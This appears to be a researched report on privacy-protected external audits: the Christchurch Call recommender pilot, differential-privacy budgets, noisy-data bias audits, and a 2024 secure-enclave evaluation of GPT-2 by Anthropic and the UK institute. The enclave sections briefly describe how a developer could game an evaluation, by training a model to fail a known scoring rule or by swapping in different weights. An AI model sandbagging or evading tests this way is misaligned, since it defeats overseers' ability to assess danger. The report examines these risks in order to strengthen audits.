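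The sources disagree about whether Dailymotion also used differential privacy. The UK case study describes the queries at both companies as differentially private. Wagh, Stibler and colleagues (2025) write in *Private Map-Secure Reduce* that Dailymotion chose manual approval instead, but they also describe one of the Dailymotion calculations as differentially private. They leave the full details to the technical report. The researchers probably added noise to some of the Dailymotion results without the company requiring it.

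The pilot used simpler technology than the announcement described. The 2022 plan named remote execution, federated learning (training a model across several sites without pooling their data), differential privacy and secure multi-party computation, with the aim of studying data spread over several sites. In the pilot, each company's log stayed on its own server and the researchers queried the logs separately. Wagh and colleagues explain that they needed no cryptographic protocol to combine the answers, because access control was enough when they added differential privacy at LinkedIn and manual approval at Dailymotion. This was a sensible choice for a pilot, but it meant that the pilot did not test the joint analysis across organisations on which Trask's argument to the senators depended.

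The researchers were outsiders to LinkedIn and Dailymotion but less independent of the software. Jiahao Chen, Jack Bandy, Dave Buckley and Ruchi Bhatia, who wrote the technical report on the pilot, also co-wrote Wagh and colleagues' paper, which lists them under OpenMined. This does not weaken their findings about the platforms, but the judgement that the pilot succeeded comes largely from OpenMined, which built the software.

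### How a privacy budget works, with invented numbers

LinkedIn's budgets are easier to understand with an example. All the numbers in it are invented.

An auditor asks how many of 1,000,000 logged sessions had a healthcare job at the top of the feed. The true count is 42,000, and the company allows ε = 0.1 for the question. The software adds to the count a random number drawn from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls away evenly on both sides. The chance of drawing noise of size x is proportional to e^(−ε|x|). At ε = 0.1 the noise has an average size of 10, and 95% of draws are smaller than about 30. The auditor might see 42,013, an error of 0.03%.

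Suppose someone deletes one of the healthcare sessions, so the true count is 41,999. To produce the same answer of 42,013, the software now has to draw 14 instead of 13, which is less likely by a factor of e^0.1, or about 1.11. The formal definition guarantees that the factor is never larger than this for any answer, so a person who sees 42,013 can hardly tell whether that one session was in the log.

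A breakdown can be surprisingly cheap. If the auditor wants the count for each of 18 industries, the whole table costs the same 0.1, because each session has one top post in one industry, and deleting the session changes only one of the 18 numbers. Separate questions about the same sessions do add up. If the company caps the total at ε = 1, the auditor has to choose between a few precise answers and many rough ones:

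| ε spent on each question | Questions before the budget runs out | Average noise in each answer | Noise relative to a count of 42,000 | Noise relative to a count of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.002% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 0.02% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 0.2% | 50% |

When the budget runs out, the server rejects further questions. Four researchers who split a budget of 1 equally would have 0.25 each, enough for two questions at 0.1 and one at 0.05. A company can also set a budget for each question without setting a total, but then the guarantee weakens with every answer. Fifty questions at 0.1 add up to a privacy loss of 5, and e^5 is about 148.

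The last column of the table matters most for an audit of extremist content, because such content may be rare on a large platform. Noise that is negligible in a count of 42,000 can make a count of 200 unreliable.

The example has so far protected one row, but in LinkedIn's data a row was a session, so a regular user could account for many rows. Removing a person with 40 sessions could change the count by up to 40, so noise that guarantees ε = 0.1 for a session guarantees only ε = 4 for that person. The factor of 1.11 becomes about 55. A company can restore the guarantee of ε = 0.1 for each person by keeping at most five sessions per user and adding five times as much noise. The average noise is then 50, which is still trivial next to 42,000 but is a quarter of a count of 200. The limit also discards most of the heaviest users' activity, and those users might be the ones who most interest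 an auditor worried about radicalisation.

LinkedIn's protection therefore depended on the size of ε, whether total ε was capped, and whether the budget applied per session or per person. Wagh and colleagues describe the guarantees as strict but give no value of ε for any query, so readers cannot judge the claim against the official US guidance, which asks for these details.

Wagh and colleagues write that the LinkedIn queries would have been impossible without mock data, but that the mock data was sometimes misleading. The mock dataset was smaller than the production dataset, and its values followed a bell curve with few outliers, while the production data had long tails and many outliers.

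Under differential privacy, a mismatch between mock and real data can make an answer inaccurate. To compute an average privately, a researcher first has to limit how large any value can be, because the noise must be big enough to hide the largest one. If no post in the mock data has more than 100 views, the researcher might set the limit at 100, and the software would then reduce every larger value to 100. If some real posts have 50,000 views, the average will be far too low. A limit of 50,000 would avoid that, but the noise would be 500 times as large. The LinkedIn team had to learn what the real data looked like from the answers to successive requests. Where there is a privacy budget, each request uses up part of it.

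### What the researchers found

At LinkedIn, the researchers compared the share of posts in each of 18 industry categories with that industry's share of US employment. Technology, finance and law had two to three times their share of the workforce, while service and government work were under-represented by similar factors. Wagh and colleagues present this as evidence that the system can uncover subtle algorithmic biases, but it is better evidence of who uses LinkedIn. Software engineers are more likely than cleaners to have a profile and to post, so their posts would be over-represented even if LinkedIn ranked everything at random. A comparison with all the posts that LinkedIn could have shown would have isolated the effect of the ranking.

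The researchers also used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally each system spread its recommendations across items. The coefficient is 0 when every item gets the same number of recommendations and close to 1 when one item gets nearly all of them.

| System | Gini coefficient | Share going to the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, AI ranker | 0.31 ± 0.02 | 25% |
| LinkedIn, traditional ranker | 0.28 ± 0.02 | 23% |
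| Dailymotion, algorithm A | 0.68 ± 0.03 | 75% |
| Dailymotion, algorithm B | 0.44 ± 0.04 | 48% |

OpenMined's summary of the pilot leads with the finding that 10% of Dailymotion videos received 75% of the recommendations. This figure is for algorithm A, the site's main recommender, which handled 77% of the traffic. On average, a video in the top tenth received 27 times as many recommendations as one outside it. The 75% figure is consistent with the reported Gini coefficient of 0.68, since an even split of recommendations within each group would give 0.65.

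The figure doesn't show how much of the concentration the algorithm caused, because viewers also concentrate on a few popular videos when they choose for themselves, and the pilot had no comparison group without recommendations, as Twitter's study did. The comparison between the companies is also weak, because OpenMined describes LinkedIn's result as an even distribution of content across users and Dailymotion's as a concentration on certain videos, which are different things to measure. LinkedIn's log also held only one post per session. Within LinkedIn, the AI ranker spread its recommendations slightly less evenly than the traditional one, but the margins of error overlap.

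The question closest to the Christchurch Call's purpose was whether Dailymotion's algorithms favoured suggestive videos. Beers and Toner report that the algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive content. Wagh and colleagues report that algorithm A recommended videos across the whole range of suggestiveness scores, while algorithms B and C recommended only videos that scored below 0.5. They take the sharp cut-off as a sign that Dailymotion separated the content deliberately, perhaps to protect advertisers' brands or to comply with regulations.

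This is the pilot's most useful result because it describes a company decision that outsiders could not easily have seen. The reassurance about amplification is weaker because the score came from Dailymotion and the researchers could not watch the videos to check it. The score also combines violence with sex, so it cannot show how the site treated violent videos in particular.

### How far the pilot removed the barriers

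On the basis of this pilot, the UK case study claims that privacy, security and intellectual property are "no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight. The claim is mostly right for statistics about large logs. LinkedIn let outsiders compute on 70 million records of what its members had seen, without any researcher seeing an individual record. Neither company handed over a copy of its data. A platform now has a weak case if it refuses a similar request by arguing that it would expose its users' data.

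The claim is too broad for AI systems in general. The researchers queried only records of past recommendations, not the recommender systems, so they could not test what LinkedIn would have shown a different user, or the same user under a different algorithm. Twitter's study could, because it had a control group. The logs also contained little intellectual property, since counting a company's recommendations reveals little about how it makes them, as Knott and colleagues had already observed of Twitter's study. Model weights are a much more valuable secret, and nobody in the pilot had to protect any from an evaluator running a model on new inputs. The researchers had no secrets to protect either, since Dailymotion's staff read all their code.

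The auditors also had to take the data on trust, since this was the least demanding of OpenMined's five setups. They would have had no way to notice if LinkedIn or Dailymotion had removed embarrassing rows beforehand, though there is no reason to think either did.

Both companies took part voluntarily and could decline any question, and LinkedIn's parent company helped fund the project. The published questions covered job advertisements, suggestive videos and the spread of recommendations, but not terrorist content, even though the Christchurch attack prompted the initiative. The omission may be because such content is rare, or because the researchers wanted an easier subject for a first attempt. Knott and colleagues had suggested getting around the rarity by measuring engagement with related material such as hate speech, but the published results don't include that either.

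Facebook, where the gunman had streamed his attack, was not involved in the pilot. Its owner, Meta, and Google sent nobody to the Call's meeting in Paris in November 2023, on the eve of the pilot's conclusion, and Macron told the BBC that "they don't want to play anymore", as RNZ (2023) reported. Privacy technology can do little about companies that are unwilling to take part. Internet Governance Forum's *The Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes* (2023), which describes a session at that year's United Nations meeting on internet policy, lists among its questions how to ensure that organisations with sensitive data are "willing and able" to use such tools. The pilot had addressed their ability to do so, for one kind of data. Beers and Toner, who are enthusiastic about the technology, expect many data owners to be less willing than LinkedIn and Dailymotion. As an example of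 a law that could oblige such owners, they cite the proposed US Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, under which the National Science Foundation would vet research projects and social media companies would have to supply them with data.

### Whether there was a second phase

The partners had always described the pilot as a first phase, and in 2022 they spoke of later phases that would bring in more companies and work towards a system ready for everyday use. After the pilot, the technical report suggested studying more platforms, following content as it spreads between them, and adding other data to measure effects in the real world. Expansion was still only a hope in early 2025. *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025), Paris Peace Forum's project description for that year's AI Action Summit in Paris, says the participants hope to build a global research network "in future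 phases".

There is no public sign that a second phase has begun. The Christchurch Call, which now has a non-profit foundation, has since partnered with ROOST, a non-profit that builds and distributes open-source safety tools for online services. In 2024 OpenMined started a trial of its software with Reddit to give researchers bulk access to the site's data. It has also used the software to help the national statistical agencies of the United States, Canada and Italy analyse their data jointly, according to Beers and Toner. The Call gained new members at the November 2023 summit, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and a year later Anthropic worked with OpenMined on a test on a language model.

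## Experiments on auditing through privacy-limited access

LinkedIn let outsiders see its records only as counts with random noise added. Two studies examine whether an auditor who sees only noisy or summarised results can still detect one kind of problem, an algorithm that treats two groups of people differently. One is a mathematical proposal for auditing social media platforms, and the other simulates audits of models that predict reoffending and health insurance coverage.

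### How platform-supported auditing works

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2022), in *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too*, proposed that platforms let vetted outsiders query their relevance estimators, which predict how likely a user is to engage with a given post or ad. Platforms use these predictions to order feeds and to help decide which ad wins the auction to be shown to a user.

Outsiders can already study ad delivery by buying ads and seeing who gets them, but the platform's predictions are only one influence on the result. If fewer women than men see an ad for an engineering job, other advertisers may have outbid the employer for women, or men may have spent more time on the site that day. A researcher published the first evidence of biased ad delivery in 2013, but others did not trace such bias to a platform's algorithm until 2019. Published code does not solve the problem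 either, since Bekavac and Mayer found that the components that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect in X's release.

Under the proposal, the auditor recruits volunteers who disclose their gender and job qualifications, then uploads the job ad with one list of men and one of women. The platform computes a relevance score for each volunteer, counts how many people in each group got each score, adds random noise to every count, and returns the noisy counts. The auditor then checks whether qualified men and qualified women got similar scores.

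The noise protects the volunteers, whose scores can reveal things they may not have told the auditor. A high score for an ad about disability insurance, for example, may mean that the person is disabled or cares for someone who is. Giving the auditor only counts, and no access to the code, training data or weights, protects the platform's business secrets. The noise does little for the company, because noise that hides one person still leaves the treatment of thousands visible, as an audit requires.

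The platform sees the ad and both lists, so it knows when it is being tested and on what question. A dishonest platform could respond with a fairer algorithm than the one it normally runs. Imana and colleagues assume that it would not. They argue that legal penalties deter cheating, citing Volkswagen's punishment, and that formal audits keep accounting fraud low enough for company accounts to be useful. But Volkswagen cheated even though it faced those penalties. They leave technical checks on a platform's honesty to future work.

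### How many more people the noise requires

The proposal's main result is a calculation of how many volunteers the auditor needs. Without noise, each group must contain at least

n ≥ (2/α²) × ln(2GS/δ)

qualified people, and with noise

n ≥ (8/α²) × ln(3GS/δ)

Here α is the largest gap between groups that the auditor will tolerate, δ is the accepted chance of a wrong measurement, G is the number of groups and S is the number of possible scores. With α = 0.2, δ = 0.05, two groups and 100 scores, the auditor needs 450 people per group without noise and 1,879 with noise, about four times as many. This ratio never exceeds 6.34. The privacy parameter ε does not appear in the formula, which holds whenever ε is larger than α/2.

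Privacy requires fewer extra people than the factor of four suggests. A measured share can be wrong because of who happened to volunteer (sampling error) or because of the noise added for privacy, and the proof allows half of the permitted error for each. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the group size, so halving its allowance quadruples the number of people needed. The noise needs much less than its half, averaging about 0.5 percentage points in a group of 1,879 at ε = 0.1, against an allowance of 5. If the proof allowed most of the permitted error for sampling, about 650 people per group would be enough at ε = 1.

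The example is also easier than many real audits because it allows the measured gap to be wrong by up to 20 percentage points (α = 0.2). The researchers chose this value as comparable to the four-fifths rule, a common test for discrimination in hiring. To measure the gap to within 5 points, an auditor would need about 7,200 people per group without noise and about 30,000 with it, while earlier outside audits used several thousand.

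The test also compares the groups one score at a time. Suppose men's scores were spread evenly from 51 to 100 and women's from 1 to 50. Each score would contain 2% of one group and none of the other, so the largest gap would be 2 percentage points and the algorithm would pass. Imana and colleagues mention a variant that would detect this difference by comparing the share of each group above each score. However, the sample sizes above are for the score-by-score test.

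### A real gap in a large group and a small one

The auditor divides each noisy count by the group's size n, so noise of r people shifts the measured share by r/n, which is larger for smaller groups.

Suppose a lender's algorithm approves 5,000 of 10,000 applicants in group A and 4,000 of 10,000 in group B. At ε = 0.1, the lender might add noise of −8 to the count for A and +13 to the count for B. The auditor then sees 4,992 and 4,013 and calculates a gap of 9.8 percentage points, close to the true gap of 10.

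With 100 applicants in each group, the true counts are 50 and 40. The same noise changes them to 42 and 53, so the auditor concludes that the algorithm favours group B by 11 points. At this group size and ε, the noise alone reverses the direction of the gap 28% of the time.

The auditor also has to allow for chance differences in who applied. Suppose the auditor reports a gap only if it is too large to plausibly result from chance and noise, and accepts false alarms in 5% of audits of fair algorithms. The table shows how often this auditor would detect the real ten-point gap.

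| Applicants in each group | No noise | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 99% | 92% |
| 100 | 30% | 28% | 7% |

With 100 applicants per group, the audit is weak even without noise, and noise at ε = 1 makes little difference. At ε = 0.1 the audit is almost worthless, since the auditor would report a gap 5% of the time even if there were none. The auditor could ask for more applicants, but a small minority group may not have more. The lender could use a larger ε, but this would weaken privacy protection for people who are often the easiest to identify.

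### Simulated audits of two prediction models

Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, tested several other ways of limiting an auditor's access. Playing the company, they trained one model to predict which of 25,835 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia would reoffend within three years, and another to predict which of 221,702 low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance. As the auditor, they measured racial gaps in the predictions on the 30% of the data kept out of training, and repeated this over 100 random splits. Both models had fairly small gaps, so the researchers also made versions with large gaps by reassigning 95% of the people with positive predictions to the disadvantaged group.

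They compared three forms of access, each of which has real precedents:

- The auditor gets only totals, such as the number of wrong predictions in each group. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights worked this way in 2021 when it investigated an algorithm that flagged fraud in childcare benefits.
- The auditor gets individual records with the model's predictions, or can query the model for them. The news organisation ProPublica had such records for its 2016 audit of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending.
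- The auditor gets individual records but no predictions, and has to train a copy of the model. The French non-profit La Quadrature du Net did something similar in 2023 with a benefit-fraud algorithm.

Zaccour and colleagues then degraded the data and checked how often the auditor's estimate stayed inside the 95% range obtained from the full data. These are the results for the versions with a large gap, with the first two forms of access:

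| What the auditor receives | Insurance model | Parole model |
|---|---|---|
| Totals for everyone, noise at ε = 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Totals for everyone, noise at ε = 0.05 | 73% | 63% |
| Totals for 1,000 people, noise at ε = 1 | 20% | 52% |
| Records for 30% of the people | 64% | 65% |
| Records for 3% of the people | 20% | 18% |
| Records without the six least important variables | under 1% | under 1% |
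| Synthetic records | under 1% | under 1% |

An estimate outside the range can still lead the auditor to the right conclusion, since a large gap usually still looks large when the estimate is somewhat off. Noisy totals rarely misled the auditor when ε was at least 0.5 for 1,000 people or 0.05 for more than 5,000. The poor figures for 1,000 people come mainly from the small sample, because at ε = 1 the noise changes each count by only one person on average.

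Small samples sometimes misled the auditor when the true gap was small. With a true gap of 7 points against Black parolees, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and 25% of samples of 500 showed a gap against White parolees instead.

Missing variables and synthetic data are more dangerous because they push the estimated gap between groups towards zero, so the auditor is likely to clear a biased algorithm. Synthetic data are artificial records generated to resemble the real ones. Every generator Zaccour and colleagues tried understated the gap, and one of them, PrivBayes, showed no gap whether the real one was large or small. Estimates were also less accurate when values were missing unevenly across groups. When 1% of the disadvantaged group's values were missing from the five most important variables, only 72% of estimates stayed in range, and only 25% did when the auditor also had to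 copy the model.

Synthetic data can work for audits if it preserves the relationships the auditor measures. In *P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025), the platform generated artificial records that kept the links between group, true outcome and prediction. At ε = 10, auditors with these records measured gaps more accurately than auditors who queried the model with made-up profiles. But ε = 10 is weak protection, since one person's data could change the probability of a given output by a factor of about 22,000, and accuracy fell as the protection grew stronger. The platform also has to know in advance which gap the auditor will look for, so the records offer little advantage over a noisy table.

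Zaccour and colleagues recommend that organisations publish noisy totals as a minimum, and tell auditors the sample size and the value of ε. They also recommend giving auditors access to real, complete individual records, because totals can show that a gap exists but not why. In *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025), a plain-language summary, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher suggest providing this access through secure access controls and remote analysis tools. They point out that incomplete data usually makes bias look smaller, so the public should take seriously a large gap that an auditor finds in imperfect data.

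Both studies concern data about people and decisions about them, and neither tested whether a language model has dangerous capabilities. They also assume that the auditor knows each person's group and, for most measures, the correct outcome. The biology test has no groups to compare, and its result is a score on 1,000 prompts. Noise at ε = 1 would change that score by about 0.1 percentage points, which is too little to hide a dangerous model. However, the noise would not protect the prompts or the weights. The studies therefore support using noisy statistics in discrimination audits but provide very little evidence about tests of frontier models.

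### Protected data in a real audit

Imana and colleagues left building their system to future work with a platform. They still ran their next audits from outside. In one, described in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024), they had to infer the demographics of the people who saw the ads.

The closest real case of an auditor working from noisy totals is the review of Meta's housing ads. In 2022 Meta settled a discrimination case with the US Department of Justice and agreed to keep the mix of people who see a housing ad close to the mix eligible to see it. For example, among ads with at least 1,000 views, 91.7% must be within 10% of the target by gender. Every four months Meta sends aggregated figures to an outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, which is paid by Meta and subject to the department's approval.

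*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that the reviewer, Guidehouse, can check little more than Meta's arithmetic. Guidehouse recalculates the gaps in ad delivery from numbers that Meta supplies, but it cannot see the underlying data and runs no test ads. Meta also adds noise to the numbers without telling Guidehouse the value of the privacy parameter ε. If Guidehouse ran its own tests and got different results, Meta could attribute the difference to noise. The paper recommends that future settlements require someone to certify how a company applies differential privacy.

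The researchers also ran pairs of identical ads, one with Meta's correction and one without. The correction brought the audiences closer to the target, but it raised the cost of reaching each person, so fewer people saw the ad for the same budget. Guidehouse could not have found this even in noiseless data, because Meta's reports omit costs and count views rather than people.

European law may give auditors broader access. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, vetted researchers can request non-public data from platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to study risks such as harm to elections or to minors. The European Commission adopted the detailed rules in July 2025, according to *When Research APIs Close the Door* by KInIT, a Slovak research institute. Bekavac and Mayer note that the law neither names source code nor excludes it.

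*Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access* (2026) compares the interfaces that the platforms already offer researchers with what they show users, and reports that the interfaces omit up to about half of the content and up to about 83% of the contextual metadata. Zaccour and colleagues' simulations suggest that such omissions can mislead an auditor more than well-chosen noise would.

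## The 2024 enclave test by Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute

A government testing whether a model could help someone build a bioweapon has to protect both its own questions and the company's weights. In 2023 the UK set up the Frontier AI Taskforce to run tests of this kind, and in June several large AI companies promised it early and deeper access to their models. On 30 October the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced in its second progress report that it was working with OpenMined on infrastructure for safety research "across governments and AI research organisations".

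OpenMined was one of 11 partners, and its job was to build the connections between organisations. Several other partners had expertise in particular dangers, such as biological weapons or deceptive models. The Taskforce had also hired Rumman Chowdhury, who formerly led the Twitter team that was meant to supply the proof of concept for the Christchurch Call initiative. Days earlier, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had said that the Taskforce's work would continue in a permanent AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in 2025.

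In their announcements, neither the Taskforce nor OpenMined mentioned secure enclaves or named a company. About a year later, in late 2024, *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, gave details of a test that OpenMined had run with staff from the institute and Anthropic. Of the paper's 33 authors, 28 worked for OpenMined, four for Anthropic and one for the institute.

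### What the test was meant to find out

The group accepted that an enclave can hide data from the machine's operator. They wanted to know whether two organisations with different ideas of what is confidential could agree on a computation and enforce that agreement without showing each other their assets.

The interviews and prototypes in *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration* informed the test. The designer had first worked with differential privacy and found it a poor fit for joint AI evaluations, because it requires a consistent way to identify individuals across datasets. When one organisation supplies a model and another supplies test questions, there may be no individuals to identify. Both sides need input privacy and input verification instead.

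Trask and colleagues planned to judge the method by how far each side trusted it with its data or model, how much staff time the coordination took, and how long each organisation needed to get approval to take part. They published timings for the coordination and some comments from participants, but not how long the approvals took, which is probably what a company considering a similar test would most want to know.

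### How the test worked

Each organisation set up its own server running PySyft, which OpenMined calls a Datasite. The servers ran on a modest cluster of at least two machines, with 8 processors and 16 gigabytes of memory. Each side loaded its asset and a mock version of it onto its server.

The enclave ran on a third machine, in Microsoft's Azure cloud. It was a confidential container, a software package that runs in memory encrypted by the hardware. The machine had an AMD processor that supports enclaves and an NVIDIA H100, the first graphics chip to support them. Language models normally run on graphics chips, so an enclave that covered only the main processor would have been of limited use. NVIDIA's enclave support was still in public beta. Enclaves on ordinary processors were older, and researchers had found several ways to attack them. The participants thought these discoveries had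 helped the technology mature.

The three machines then had to be able to reach one another. One party started each connection, the receiving party opened its firewall to that sender only, and both had to approve the link. After that, the evaluation went through five steps:

1. A researcher inspected the mock model and the mock questions to see what kind of test was possible.
2. The researcher wrote the evaluation in Python, tried it on the mock assets and submitted it. Policies attached to the code set out which inputs it could use, who would receive the output and under what conditions it could run.
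3. Anthropic and the institute each reviewed the code and policies. Each could also check the enclave's attestation, which covered its software from the firmware up to PySyft. When satisfied, each side signed its approval.
4. The two servers sent the real assets to the enclave over encrypted channels, and the enclave ran the approved code.
5. The enclave sent the result to the researcher, deleted what remained and shut down.

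A shared log let both sides see every action in the project. The participants stress that nobody had to trust the cloud provider or the holder of the cloud account, so either organisation could have hosted the enclave. This is true of the machine's memory, but both sides still relied on NVIDIA and Microsoft to check the attestation. Microsoft therefore ran both the machine and one of the services that verified it. The participants note that anyone can run such a service, but both sides would then have to trust whoever runs it.

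In PySyft's ordinary workflow, as described in its manual, the data owner sees the result before releasing it, but in the 2024 test only the researcher who started the computation received the result. This is better for audits because a company has to approve a test before it knows the score. But nobody checks the output for leaks before it leaves the enclave, so the reviewers have to catch any code that would copy the weights into the result.

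### Public stand-ins for secret assets

Both sides used public material, which the group treated as if it were secret. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a freely downloadable model that OpenAI released in 2019, in place of one of its own models. The institute supplied five rows of CAMEL Biology, a public set of biology questions and answers, in place of its confidential tests. The table shows what the design hid.

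| Item | Visible to Anthropic | Visible to the institute |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | No |
| Model architecture | Yes | Yes |
| Biology questions | No | Yes |
| Evaluation code | Yes | Yes |

The institute could see the architecture because both sides had to read and sign all the code that ran in the enclave, and that code describes the model's structure. This did no harm with GPT-2 because its design is public. For a current model it could be a serious obstacle, because a company that has found a better architecture has good reason to hide it. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms, including better architectures, halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

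Beers and Toner report that Anthropic could also read the evaluation code. The code does not contain the questions, but it can reveal how the evaluator words the prompts, how many questions there are and what counts as a correct answer. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a developer who learns that an evaluator will measure only how many true cases a classifier catches, and raises that number by making the classifier flag almost everything. In a biology test, a company that knew the scoring rule could train its model to give answers that would be scored as wrong even if an expert would find them useful.

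Reading each other's code was also the main way the two sides knew what the enclave would do with their secrets, so hiding the code would weaken the approval step. Trask and colleagues hoped to hide the architecture through deferred execution. The researcher would specify operations on the model, and software on the other side would run them later. Beers and Toner wrote in early 2025 that OpenMined was also working on ways to keep the evaluator's code private.

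### Twenty-eight minutes, 71 seconds and "under two hours"

The participants, all on one call, took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to put the computation together, approve it and get the result. They spent 1 minute and 11 seconds of that waiting for the assets to reach the enclave, the code to run and the result to come back. They spent the rest, about 96% of the total, reading, discussing and approving.

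Trask and colleagues blame the 71 seconds on immature software, which more engineering could speed up. They say the graphics chip itself loses less than 5% of its speed in enclave mode. In a later paper on the 2026 Gemini test, they attribute this figure to NVIDIA's engineers, who have an interest in a low number. However, the figure agrees with the timings Rajore and colleagues published for a 7-billion-parameter model.

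Beers and Toner write that running the evaluation took "under two hours" once the model and dataset were in the enclave. Taken literally, this covers only the computation, which the participants timed at no more than 71 seconds including the transfers. "Under two hours" is most likely a loose upper limit for the whole session, though it could also come from another run or include time spent on set-up and repairs. The participants' figures are better to use because they timed the call and explain what each number covers. Beers and Toner were also not entirely detached observers, because the grants programme that Toner directs at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has funded OpenMined, according to CSET.

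These figures leave out the time spent setting up the servers, changing the firewalls and drawing up any legal agreements. Half an hour is very short compared with the negotiations that outside studies usually require, but timing began only after both organisations had agreed to take part and everyone had joined the call.

The participants still saw the half-hour review as the problem to solve, with good reason. The evaluation only asked a small model five questions. Code for a real evaluation would be longer and take longer to review, and evaluators often revise their code after the first results. Reviewing ten versions at 27 minutes each, with everyone present, would take each participant four and a half hours.

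### What the participants said was missing

Anthropic and the institute list scale first among the areas for future work. The test fitted on one H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. GPT-2's largest version has 1.5 billion parameters and takes up about 3 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. At the same precision, a model with a trillion parameters would take up 2,000 gigabytes, so its weights alone would fill 25 H100s. The evaluation would have to run across a cluster of enclaves, and the two organisations would need ways to schedule the work, track its progress and agree on who pays.

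A cluster could also leak secrets in a way that a single chip does not. Encryption hides what the chips send one another, but an observer may still see when and how much they send. For example, a model that passes each word through only a few of its many parts could produce a different pattern of traffic from one that uses every part each time. The participants warned that such timings could reveal proprietary information about a model and said researchers had to address this.

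People on the call also found that the process showed them too much technical detail. They wanted something like a web browser's padlock, which indicates a secure connection without requiring users to inspect certificates. The padlock shows only that the connection is encrypted, however, and fraudulent websites have one too. A similar sign for enclaves could show a manager at the institute that the approved software had run, but somebody would still need to judge whether that software was a good test. Two years later, the team behind the Gemini test still described such a sign as an eventual goal.

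The group also wanted to hide the architecture, make enclaves more efficient, improve data transfer, and try the method on other kinds of AI, such as systems that analyse images.

Bucknall and colleagues, writing a few months later, agreed about the visible architecture and added that the test covered only benchmarking, in which a model answers a fixed set of questions. Trask and colleagues thought this mattered little because researchers could submit any Python code, so existing tools for attacking or probing a model would fit the same procedure. That is plausible for automated tools, but the procedure is harder to use for a person who tries to talk a model out of its safeguards and has to read each answer before writing the next prompt. The enclave would then have to send out answers throughout the session, instead of one result at the end, and the company would have to approve that in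 advance.

### What five questions to GPT-2 can establish

The test provides no evidence about any model's knowledge of biology, and the group did not intend it to. They do not report a score, and one based on five questions would be imprecise. If a model answered three correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would be about 15% to 95%.

The test showed that the parts work together. Two organisations connected their servers to an enclave in a third company's cloud, checked its attestation, approved the same code and got a result. To the participants' knowledge, nobody had done this across two organisations with NVIDIA's new chips before. The size of the assets hardly matters to this finding, because the enclave goes through the same steps for five questions as for 1,000.

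The test showed that an honest evaluation could go ahead with the protections in place, but it provides much less evidence of how secure they would be against a dishonest participant. Everybody cooperated, and the account describes no attempt to smuggle data out through the code, swap in a different program or attack the enclave.

The group most wanted to know whether two wary organisations could reach agreement. Using public assets as stand-ins weakened the test most on this question, because it removed most of the reasons to be wary. If an Anthropic reviewer had missed a flaw in the code, the leaked model would have been one that anyone could already download. With the weights of an unreleased model at stake, the company's security staff and lawyers would probably take far longer than 27 minutes, and might refuse.

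Using stand-ins was still sensible, because NVIDIA's enclaves were in beta and trying new software on a company's most valuable asset would have been reckless. The test exposed the architecture problem while it was harmless. OpenMined wrote in 2026 that the test had given useful feedback on security and ease of use but had missed the central milestone of two organisations protecting genuinely confidential assets. That milestone was reached only with the Gemini test that year.

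Beers and Toner judged the test more generously. They wrote that it showed that a government body and an AI company can jointly govern evaluations of frontier models, and that the "foundational research challenges" of scaling up were already solved. But the test used GPT-2, which was five years old by then and far from the frontier. The participants also listed problems that they thought still needed research, such as leaks through timing and the hidden architecture.

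The participants' list leaves out the risk that a company swaps in a different model. The attestation covered the software in the enclave but could not show that the weights Anthropic sent in were those of a model it sells. With GPT-2, the institute could have checked the weights by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with that of the public copy, but a secret model has no public copy. Beers and Toner list protection against such a swap among the possible features of future set-ups.

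## Proposals of 2025 and 2026 to protect both company and auditor

In February 2025, after the 2024 enclave test and the Christchurch Call pilot, Beers and Toner published an article concluding that the technology was ready and that policymakers could turn their attention to the law. In March, two other groups of researchers published less confident accounts of the same technology. In January 2026, a new institute argued that AI needs a profession of auditors, as finance has.

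### The case for turning to law

Beers and Toner believe outsiders should be able to examine any AI system that affects large numbers of people. They argue that privacy, security and intellectual property are no longer "conclusive excuses" for refusing, because OpenMined's software now lets outsiders get answers without seeing a company's data or systems. In their view, companies that still refuse are simply unwilling, which legislators can address.

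They recommend access through the PySyft workflow, with an enclave when the evaluator also has something to keep confidential. They also recommend two legal changes. A safe harbour would stop companies from suing good-faith auditors or suspending their accounts. Legislation would oblige owners to cooperate with important research they would rather decline, as the proposed US Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would for social media companies.

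The argument depends most on the claim that the technology is mature, and the evidence for that claim was the two pilots. The Christchurch Call pilot supports it well for stored logs. The enclave test supports it much less, because both sides used public stand-ins. In their 2024 report on that test, Trask and colleagues wrote that the practical feasibility of secure computation for AI evaluations "remains unproven". So in February 2025 the technology was mature enough for statistics about user data but not for the weights of a frontier model.

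Later experience has partly vindicated them. After the 2026 Gemini test, Trask and colleagues wrote that the human work of legal agreements and code review had replaced computation as the main bottleneck. The team has yet to show that the method works across the many linked chips that the largest models need.

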